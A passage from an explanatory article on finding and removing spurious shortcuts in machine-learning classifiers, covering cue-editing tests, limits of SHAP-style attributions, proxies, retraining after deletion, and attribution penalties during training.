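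UNMASK requires a p-value below 0.01, or a z above about 2.3, so this cue passes easily. For a fair comparison, the 800 texts should also exclude any whose correct label is the cue's label, because the classifier would be right to give them that label.

A high z shows only that the cue and the mistakes occur together. If texts with "never" tend to be shorter, the classifier might be reacting to their length. To test whether the classifier uses the cue, UNMASK has GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove it. Code checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model labels the new text without seeing the original label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again. UNMASK counts a cue as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the cue's label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

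All ten cues passed the screening test for both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model that was trained more extensively. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten.

| Cue | Label it suggests | Average change (points) | Edited pairs | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implication | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
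| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "There" or "is" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "Always" in the premise, "never" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 | 27 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The last cue had the strongest association with its label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it, but their evidence is weak. The average fall was almost as large as for negation, and with only 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed in BERT.

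A reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The errors could still affect the results. The original texts had the cue's label, and a good classifier should become less confident in that label if an edit makes it wrong. Five of the 50 edits checked for this task had changed the label. If 10% of all edits did so, they could lower the average probability by up to ten points even if the classifier used no shortcut. The real effect is probably much smaller, since the five were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely". A control that changed as many words but kept the cue would have helped to rule this out, but the study reports none.

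One published edit shows two further difficulties. It changes a claim that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take a certain form to say that they "cannot". The claim is still negative, but the code counts the negation as removed because "cannot" is not on its list of negation words. The edit also removes four cues at once, so the change in probability is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

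UNMASK tested 13 cues, including the words "superb" and "stupid", across two film-review datasets and confirmed none of them. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the result suggests only that the classifier did not depend on those particular words, and it may still have used praise and criticism.

### Why an attribution cannot replace the test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attributions can be no better than guessing for finding out how a model responds to a feature. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

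- *Completeness* is the same as SHAP's local accuracy: the attributions add up to the change in the score from the baseline.
- *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME and the plain gradient are outside the theorem.

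Suppose a designer wants to know whether small changes in a tag's brightness affect the score. The tag's brightness is 0.5 in the X-ray and 0 in the baseline. If brightness is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution as the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution | Responds to small changes |
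|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | No |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |

An attribution of zero fits both A and B, and an attribution of 0.5 fits both C and D. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features. The theorem states that for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, there are models that behave in those two ways and have the same attribution. It follows that, in the worst case, any rule based on the attribution alone satisfies

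specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "yes, the model responds" and specificity is the chance of correctly answering "no". A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range being tested. It also assumes that the model could be almost any piecewise linear function, as a reasonably large neural network could be, so it does not apply to linear models.

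The theorem does not show that SHAP usually fails, and it addresses a different question from the one designers usually have. A designer who paints out a tag makes a large change, often all the way to the baseline. In the table, painting the tag black would change the scores of C and D by 0.5 and leave those of A and B unchanged, as the attributions indicate. But with more than one feature, SHAP can also be wrong about the effect of such a change. Suppose a model scores 0.4 with neither tag nor opacity, 0.2 with only the tag, 0.6 with only the opacity and 0.8 with both. The tag lowers the score by 0.2 if it is added first and raises it by 0.2 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero. Yet removing it from the full image lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6.

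Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could identify the features with the largest effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is little evidence about tags, because each feature was a single pixel.

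Querying the model directly avoids the theorem because it measures the behaviour in question. Suppose the score cannot change by more than L for each unit of change in the feature, and the designer wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. She tries n random values in that range and answers "yes" if any of them changes the score enough. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this never gives a false "yes" for a model that ignores the feature, and that

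sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply if many features can change independently. Ten pixels would need roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of over 90%. Painting out the whole tag takes only one extra query per image, so it is a good first test.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on different copies of the same information, a single fixed ranking cannot be correct for both.

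### How well attributions predict the results of interventions

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) checked LIME and SHAP on models that predict Californian house prices and red wine quality. Metamorphic testing checks software whose correct output is unknown by testing whether expected relations between outputs hold. For example, changing a highly ranked feature should affect the prediction more than changing a low-ranked one. The table shows how often five such relations failed.

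| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature has more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
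| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The fourth row shows that a low score is not enough reason to dismiss a suspected feature. The third suggests that differences between two models' explanations often don't match the differences in their behaviour, so a designer should not choose a model just because its attributions leave out the tag.

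Even a perfect explanation can be expected to fail some of these tests, because the researchers added a fixed amount to each feature, which tests slopes, while SHAP measures contributions. In the f = 2a + b example, SHAP correctly ranks b first but would still fail the first relation. The study also used only 50 test inputs per dataset, and some of the altered inputs may have been unrealistic.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied the language model GPT-2 Small using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained simple classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and explained the classifiers with SHAP and other methods. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference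 for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

For the more complex of the two classifiers, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their attributions had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effects measured by intervening on GPT-2, and did not reliably predict the direction of those effects. Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that they had found the features GPT-2 used. The mismatch may be partly because the attributions explained the classifier while the interventions changed GPT-2, and the two may use different features.

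In another test, the researchers either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added an emotional clause to a neutral one. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the internal features that changed above those that didn't. SHAP's AUC was 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The experiment covers one layer of a small model from 2019, but it gives designers a reason to examine inputs that contain the suspected cue, since attributions may not reveal the effect of its absence.

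It is also possible to build a model so that its explanations look innocent.

### Whether the cue is spurious

An intervention can show that a model uses a cue, but not whether the model should use it. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on classifiers that detect toxic online comments. Removing religious words such as "muslim" lowered the probability BERT gave that a comment was toxic by 43 points on average. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, the largest effect of any cue.

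UNMASK lists both mentions of religion and insults as spurious, but they call for different decisions. Mentioning a religion does not make a comment toxic, so a designer would want the classifier to stop relying on it. Insults are often what makes a comment toxic, and a moderation system that ignored them would miss many toxic comments. They would be a much less reliable sign if the classifier also had to judge comments that quote abuse in order to report it.

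## What happens when the feature is deleted and the model retrained?

The best-documented case of deletion and retraining is a newsgroup classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained this support vector machine to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, but it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", that have no connection to either subject.

For an external test, the researchers collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They manually deleted many of the words that seemed unlikely to generalize and retrained the same type of classifier.

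Cleaning lowered accuracy on held-out messages from 94.0% to 88.6% and raised it on the web pages from 57.3% to 69.0%. Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion that applied to them. The retrained classifier was still much worse on web pages than on messages, perhaps because people write the two differently, or because some spurious words remained.

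### Crowd workers clean a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked whether people with no training in machine learning could remove spurious features. They showed each online crowd worker ten messages, along with the ten words that LIME ranked highest in each message. The workers marked the words that the classifier should not use.

Ten workers took part in the first round, and the researchers trained a new classifier for each of them without the words that person had marked. They then showed explanations of each new classifier to five more workers and retrained it separately for each worker, which produced 50 classifiers. A third round produced 250, each shaped by three people's deletions. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

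Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages existed. It rose more when submodular pick chose the messages than when the researchers drew them at random. Each path removed about 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random messages. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, since at least half of them chose 174 of the 200.

A worker saw at most 100 different words in a round, so a typical path deleted at least two thirds of the words on display. Many of these were probably harmless, but a text contains so many other words that losing a few useful ones does little damage. Losing a few useful columns from a 20-column table would do more. The experiment had no group that chose words without seeing explanations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from LIME and how much from common sense.

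### The procedure

A designer can follow much the same steps:

1. Choose the external test before deleting anything. If she picks deletions by looking at the external score, she is fitting the model to that test and needs another one for the final check.
2. Delete the feature from the training data and from all the data that the model will later receive.
3. Train a new model from the start, so that nothing remains of the old rule.
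4. Compute attributions for the new model, because it may rely on something else.
5. Repeat until the highest-ranked features are ones that she can justify and further deletions no longer improve the results on external data.

Held-out accuracy should fall after retraining, because the deleted feature still predicts the label in the held-out data. If accuracy hardly changes, either the old model made little use of the feature or the new one uses a substitute. In the newsgroups data, deleting the headers was not enough, because the classifier then started using the names of people who posted often.

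### Why hiding the feature is not enough

A quicker repair would be to keep the old model and hide the feature whenever the model makes a prediction. This can fail, as the earlier example of the two hospitals shows. The model had learned to call patients ill if there was a tag and healthy otherwise, so if the designer paints out every tag, it calls everybody healthy.

| | Hospitals A and B | New hospital |
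|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 30% |
| Old model with tags painted out | 50% | 70% |
| Retrained model that uses the lungs | 75% | 75% |

The model now misses all 150 ill patients at the new hospital, even though its 70% accuracy there looks like an improvement. Hiding the tag removes the evidence the old rule used, but it doesn't teach the model anything about lungs.

Hiding a feature can also cause missingness bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examines ROAR, a procedure that deals with this bias by training a new model on the altered data. Researchers use ROAR to compare attribution methods. They delete the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrain, and measure how far accuracy falls.

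Deleting a feature and retraining shows what a new model can do without it, but the right way to find out what the present model uses is to change its input. Suppose a table has two identical columns and the model uses only the first. Scrambling the first column could ruin the predictions, while deleting it and retraining would not make them worse, because the new model can use the second.

### Proxies

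The identical column is an extreme example of a proxy. Most proxies are imperfect copies, but they can still preserve much of a shortcut. Suppose the tag predicts the label for 80% of patients, and that the model also receives each patient's postcode. The postcodes fall into two areas, one around each hospital, and the area matches the tag for 90% of patients, whether or not the tag is right about their illness. If the designer deletes the tag, a model that uses only the postcode is right with probability

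0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74

The first term covers patients whose postcode matches their tag and whose tag is right. The second covers patients whose postcode points to a different tag from their own and whose own tag is wrong, so the two errors cancel out. Held-out accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, and a designer could easily mistake this drop for the effect of a successful repair.

Several weak proxies together can have the same effect. If three features each match the tag for 80% of patients, with independent errors, a majority vote of the three matches the tag for 89.6% and correctly predicts the label for about 74%, the same as the postcode.

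Most research on proxies concerns characteristics such as sex and race, which a model may not be allowed to use. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) says that simply removing such a characteristic is ineffective because other features contain the same information, individually, like the name on a CV, or in combination, like a browsing history. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) cites a recruiting model that favoured men because its training data were mostly about men. Removing explicit mentions of gender did not fix this because the model could still use clues such as the name of an all-women college.

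The old model's attributions may not reveal these replacements, because a model can ignore an informative feature that duplicates another (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, 2025). *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced ROAR, acknowledges that importance must be recomputed after each retraining for very simple models with redundant features, but considers this unnecessary for deep networks when the aim is to compare attribution methods. For a designer who wants to remove a shortcut, missing a proxy is a bigger problem than the extra work of computing new attributions.

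She can also look for proxies before retraining by training a second model to predict the deleted feature from the remaining ones. If the second model predicts it well, the remaining features still contain the information, and the model's attributions suggest which ones.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for single features. It was designed for lending, where the law restricts the use of characteristics such as race and age, but it would work for a tag. The test looks for any range of a feature's values in which the share of tagged patients reaches a threshold

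T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the share of tagged patients overall and B is the strength of evidence that the designer requires. For B = 19, the threshold is 95% if half of all patients have a tag, but only 37% if 3% do. A fixed threshold of 95% would make proxies for rare groups very hard to detect.

Sharma's test uses the most revealing range because an average can hide strong evidence that applies to only a few patients. If a ward code appears only on the records of a few tagged patients, its overall correlation with the tag is weak, but a model can still use it to identify those patients with certainty. The result depends heavily on B. In the example, 90% of patients in hospital A's postcode area have a tag, so the odds of a tag are 9 to 1 there and 1 to 1 overall. That is evidence of strength 9, so a designer who set B to 19 would not flag the postcode. Testing one feature at a time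 would also miss the three weak proxies.

Deleting every proxy can remove useful information as well. Sharma gives the example of the length of a person's credit history, which helps to predict whether they will repay a loan but also reveals their age. A lender could cap the longest histories instead of deleting the column. Sharma generalises this idea by adding a correction to the feature, calculated from the model's other features:

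adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

Training fits g to make the adjusted feature less revealing while keeping the correction small. On synthetic and public data, adjusted features were weaker proxies and gave more accurate predictions than deletion. But this method also treats each proxy separately, so the designer still needs to check what the features reveal together.

### Deleting concepts from an image model

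A designer often cannot delete a shortcut from an image, but she may be able to delete the model's representation of it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, studied models that score an image for concepts such as "forest" or "olive crown" and then predict the label from those scores. One type, PIP-Net, represents each concept by patches of training images, while another, Post-hoc CBM, uses words.

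Six people looked through the concepts of models trained on Waterbirds and MetaShift, two photograph datasets with known spurious correlations, and marked the concepts that seemed spurious. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst.

| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
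|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Deleted, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts to draw on, while Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 and had relied little on the useful ones.

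Ordinary retraining did little better than the original model in three of the four cases. The backgrounds were still in the photographs and still predicted the label, so the models could learn them again through other concepts. After background concepts such as "forest" and "tree" were deleted, the retrained Post-hoc CBM had "bamboo" among its five most important concepts for landbirds. The main difference from the newsgroups experiment is that deleting the word "Posting" there removed it from the data.

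*CBDebug*, the researchers' own method, also changes the training data. It gives each image the weight

weight = u / (1 − u)

where u is the estimated probability that the image's combination of label and unwanted concepts came from a copy of the data with shuffled labels, and not from the real data. In the two-hospital example, 400 patients are tagged and ill, 400 are untagged and healthy, and there are 100 of each of the other two combinations. Shuffling the labels would give about 250 of each. The common combinations therefore get a weight of 250/400 = 0.625, and the rare ones a weight of 250/100 = 2.5. Each combination then counts as 250 patients, and the tag no longer predicts the label.

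CBDebug also mixes pictures of unwanted concepts into the images that follow the shortcut, such as bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. It had the best worst-group accuracy in three of the four cases. The exception was Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, where the weights alone did slightly better, at 55.6%. Results there varied by about 16 points between sessions, so the exact ranking means little, but the advantage over ordinary retraining is large.

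The researchers also replaced the six people with a language model. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Leaking columns in linked tables

Two studies from September 2026 tested whether attributions can be used to delete leaking columns automatically. Both used models that predict from a database of linked tables. Such a model receives some labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows, without further training of its main network. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) added columns derived from the label to the labelled rows only. The new rows lacked these columns, just as they would lack a field that staff fill in after the outcome.

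The researchers scored every column with Integrated Gradients, deleted those with unusually high scores, and measured the model's performance again. The scores came from a simple linear classifier that stood in for the final part of the model, so they were only a guide to what the model used. The table shows macro-F1 for three tasks when three leaking columns were in the same data table as the label.

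| Task | No leak | With leak | After deletion | Leaking columns deleted | Other columns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| user-ignore | 0.722 | 0.470 | 0.612 | 3 of 3 | 16 |
| user-repeat | 0.626 | 0.530 | 0.566 | 3 of 3 | 16 |
| study-outcome | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.434 | 2 of 3 | 0 |

In the first two tasks, the method found every leaking column but also deleted 16 legitimate ones. When the researchers ran it on the user-ignore data without any leak, it deleted 17 columns and lowered the score from 0.722 to 0.622. That loss is almost as large as the gap that remained after the method removed the real leak, so deleting legitimate columns can probably account for most of that gap. In the third task, the method deleted no legitimate columns but missed one of the three leaking ones. The score did not recover at all with that column left in, but deleting all three restored it.

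In two other tasks, the leak did not change the model's score and the method deleted nothing. The leaking columns still ranked above most others, which suggests that the ranking was more useful than the cut-off.

The companion study, *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (Upendra, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), covered 13 tasks and five versions of the model. When the leaking columns were in the same table as the label, the five highest-ranked columns included at least one of them in 88% of runs. With 20 leaking columns spread over several tables, the figure was 94%. The figure fell to 12% when the only leaking columns were one link away from the label's table, and to zero when they were two links away. These more distant columns usually had little effect on the predictions, partly because the model often could not reach them.

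The study also compared Integrated Gradients with two other ways of ranking columns. *Mutual information* measures how much information a column gives about the label, without using the model. *Leave-one-column-out* deletes each column in turn and measures the model's performance. The table gives the AUC for ranking leaking columns above the others.

| Location of leaking columns | Integrated Gradients | Mutual information | Leave-one-column-out |
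|---|---|---|---|
| Same table as the label | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| One link away | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Two links away | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| All three, with 20 columns | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Integrated Gradients did well where the leak mattered most. It scores all the columns together, while leave-one-column-out needs a separate evaluation for each. Automatic deletion was again unreliable. In one run it removed ten legitimate columns along with all three leaking ones, and performance got worse.

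The researchers also tested automatic deletion on real sales records, in which some fields might reveal others. Including the suspect fields lowered average macro-F1 from 0.362 to 0.293, and automatic deletion raised it only to 0.294. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests because the researchers had not confirmed that all these fields would be unavailable in practice.

A sensible compromise is to take the five or ten highest-ranked columns, find out when and how each is recorded, and delete the doubtful ones individually, measuring performance after each deletion. Columns that duplicate one another should also be deleted as a group, because removing only one may not affect performance.

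### When deletion lowers accuracy

Deleting a spurious feature can make a model less accurate. One reason is that the remaining features may be too noisy to predict the label well. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that accuracy can fall even when the remaining features determine the label exactly.

Suppose the label is y = 2a + 2b + 2c, where a, b and c are genuine features, and a fourth feature is s = a + 2b − 2c. The only training example has a = 1 and b = c = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many linear models fit this example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as common training methods tend to do.

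Without s, that model is 2a. With s, it is a + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. Substituting the formula for s turns the second model into 2a + 2b − 2c. This gives b, which was zero in the training data, the correct weight, but gives c's weight the wrong sign.

| Test case | True label | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
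| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting s therefore harms people like those in the first row and helps people like those in the second. In general,

increase in average squared error from deleting s = 2wk − w²v

where w is the model's weight for s. To find k and v, take only the parts of s and y that come from kinds of variation missing from the training data. Then v is the average square of that part of s, and k is the average of that part of s multiplied by that part of y. In the first row, w = 1, k = 4 and v = 4, so the squared error rises by 4. In the second, k = −4 and the squared error falls by 12.

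The proof assumes a linear model, no noise, and more features than training examples. It also assumes that s depends on the genuine features in exactly the same way in the training and test data. This last condition matters most for a designer. A hospital's tag does not meet it, because a new hospital can tag everybody. Khani and Liang also prove that if s can change independently of the other features, the model that uses it has the larger worst-case error. The first proof is therefore a reason to expect side effects from deletion, but it does not justify trusting a feature whose meaning varies from place to place.

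Similar effects appeared in experiments that did not meet all these conditions. In one, a small neural network learned from 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input recording whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
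| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but one group gained 26 points and another lost 11. Accuracy rose for the groups in which earrings were misleading. A designer who wanted the model to work where fewer people wear both would probably accept this tradeoff. When the researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it was correct for both values of the earrings input, the first model's accuracy fell to 66.7%, while the second's stayed at 82.5%. The photographs still showed the earrings, though, so the second model may still have used them.

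The changes were larger in toxic-comment detection. Khani and Liang replaced 17 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a single placeholder. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40. Some of that loss may reflect bad labels, since annotators had marked comments such as "username is gay" as toxic. Some comments are also toxic when they name one group but not another, and no model can tell them apart once the names are replaced.

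Deleting one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. In the photographs, a model with inputs for both hair colour and earrings scored 37.0% on people with earrings only. Without the hair-colour input, it scored 33.3%. Deleting a genuine feature by mistake carries the same risk. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) proves that, in a linear model, removing genuine features raises the weight of a spurious feature that is positively correlated with what they contributed. For example, deleting webbed feet from a model of waterbirds may make it rely more on the water.

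Khani and Liang suggest a remedy for designers who have plenty of unlabelled data. The model with the spurious feature labels those data, and a new model without the feature then learns from both the real and predicted labels. In the lipstick experiment, this raised overall accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2% and kept accuracy at 58.7% for people with earrings only. The new model can also learn the old one's mistakes, so the designer should check each group separately.

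### When to keep the feature

A leaking column must always be deleted, because its information will be missing when the model is used. For other features, the decision depends on whether their connection to the label will still hold then. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used every available feature with models restricted to features that cause the outcome, on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data. On every task, the models with all the features were more accurate, both on the population they were trained on and on new ones. A feature's lack of causal influence is therefore not enough reason to delete it.

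If deletion lowers accuracy on external data as well as on held-out data, the feature was probably useful. It may have been a suppressor, or a real but imperfect sign, like insults in a toxicity detector. In that case, it is better to keep the feature and collect examples in which it misleads the model. The same applies if deletion seriously harms a group the model has to serve.

In the two-hospital example, the designer could add X-rays of 300 healthy patients from hospital A and 300 ill patients from hospital B. Each hospital would then have 400 of each, and the tag would no longer predict illness. Khani and Liang prove that such balance does not guarantee that a model will ignore a feature or that deleting it will be harmless, because the effect also depends on how the other features vary. The new patients should therefore vary in age, severity and other traits relevant to the diagnosis.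 More data can also help in itself. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

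## What can be done when the shortcut is not a separate feature?

Deleting a column of data can't remove a tag on an X-ray, because the same pixels may show something else in another image. If the designer knows where the tag is, the simplest repair is to edit the images and retrain the network. Otherwise, she can change the training objective or how the network represents the tag internally.

### Editing the images

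If the tag is always in the same corner, she can crop that corner or paint over it, but she should do this to every image, including those without a tag. In the two-hospital example, painting black squares over only the 500 tags would leave 500 images with a square and 500 without, and the square would predict illness exactly as well as the tag did.

She can also keep the tag but break its link with the label. Within each hospital and diagnosis, she picks half of the patients at random, makes sure their X-rays have a tag, and removes any tags from the others. Tags then appear on half of the ill patients' X-rays and half of the healthy patients' X-rays. Pasting a tag onto all 1,000 images would make it equally uninformative, but the network would never see an untagged X-ray in training and might handle one badly later.

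Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that removing a known spurious feature from the data is simpler and more effective than penalising a network for using it. That seems right for a hospital tag in an empty corner of an X-ray. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe harder cases. A cue can overlap tissue a doctor needs to see, so masking it removes real evidence. A slight difference in colour or brightness between scanners leaves no specific region to mask. Retraining also requires the full training set and can be expensive. Editing out the tag still leaves every other sign of the hospital in place, and Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray.

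Marking the cue by hand in thousands of images is slow. Pahde and colleagues partly automate this by finding the pattern of activity inside the network that occurs with the cue, then using layer-wise relevance propagation to show which pixels produce that pattern. This worked less well for a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view. The networks responded mainly to the circle's border, so the resulting masks missed most of the black area.

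### Measuring a repair by group

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of any of these repairs because the old shortcut still works on most held-out images. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups, usually one for each combination of label and shortcut, and measure accuracy in each. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of these figures, and *average group accuracy*, which is their mean, with each group counting equally regardless of size. The table shows both measures for the two hospitals, assuming that the lung model is equally good in every group.

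| Group | Patients | Tag rule | Lung model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tagged | 400 | 100% | 75% |
| Healthy, untagged | 400 | 100% | 75% |
| Ill, untagged | 100 | 0% | 75% |
| Healthy, tagged | 100 | 0% | 75% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 80% | 75% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 75% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 75% |

Overall accuracy favours the tag rule, while both group measures favour the lung model.

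### Penalising attributions during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed leaving the images alone and penalising the network for responding to the wrong parts of them. Somebody first makes a mask A for each image, with a 1 for every forbidden pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. For one image, their "right for the right reasons" loss is

loss = −Σ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ Σ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σ log ŷₖ)² + γ Σ θⱼ²

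The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the probability the network gives class k. The second term takes the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each pixel xᵢ. Multiplying by Aᵢ leaves only the forbidden pixels, and squaring penalises positive and negative gradients alike. The third term, called weight decay, keeps the network's weights θⱼ small. The constants λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties.

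Suppose a network that relies on the tag has a first term of 0.30 and a squared gradient of 0.25 in the tag's region. Another network uses the lungs and has a first term of 0.40 and a squared gradient of 0 in that region. Ignoring weight decay, λ = 1 gives totals of 0.55 and 0.40, so training favours the network that uses the lungs. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.325 and 0.40, so training still favours the one that relies on the tag.

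The penalty has the same weakness as gradient heatmaps. Suppose the score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 as the tag's brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.5 the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, yet the tag still adds 0.5 to the score.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient that the network could have if the forbidden pixels changed by up to some amount ε:

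penalty = λ · max ‖A · gradient at (x + A · ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε

In the example, an ε of 0.5 would include the steep part of the curve. If the gradient in the forbidden region never exceeds δ within that range, no change of size ε there can move the score by more than δ · ε. (The limit that Ghitu and colleagues derive is slightly looser.)

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so researchers tried three approximations. One samples random changes and takes the worst. Another searches for a bad change step by step, as an attacker would. Both can miss the true maximum. The third, called *certified*, starts from the range of values each forbidden pixel may take and calculates the range that every later step in the network could produce. The result is always at least as large as the true maximum, and often larger.

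They tested these versions on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade matches the digit in training and is random in testing. They measured how widely the gradient at the patch could vary when the patch changed. The average was 497 after ordinary training, 4.35 with the original penalty and 0.93 with the certified version. These numbers measure how stable the gradient is, not how much the network's answers change, and the certified version has an advantage because its training directly reduces this quantity. For the rest of the image, the figure fell from 332 to 7.7 with the original penalty but only to 39.4 with the certified one, so the original penalty seems to have made the network less responsive to the digit as well.

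Accuracy is a more independent test. Each cell below gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The researchers defined the groups separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Original penalty | Step-by-step search | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 63.9 / 22.4 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 93.5 / 89.5 | 97.0 / 94.7 |
| Skin images with a planted patch | 50.3 / 48.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 72.3 / 70.5 | 78.2 / 78.1 |
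| Film reviews with a planted word | 50.0 / 0.1 | 71.4 / 64.7 | 86.8 / 83.0 | Not tested |
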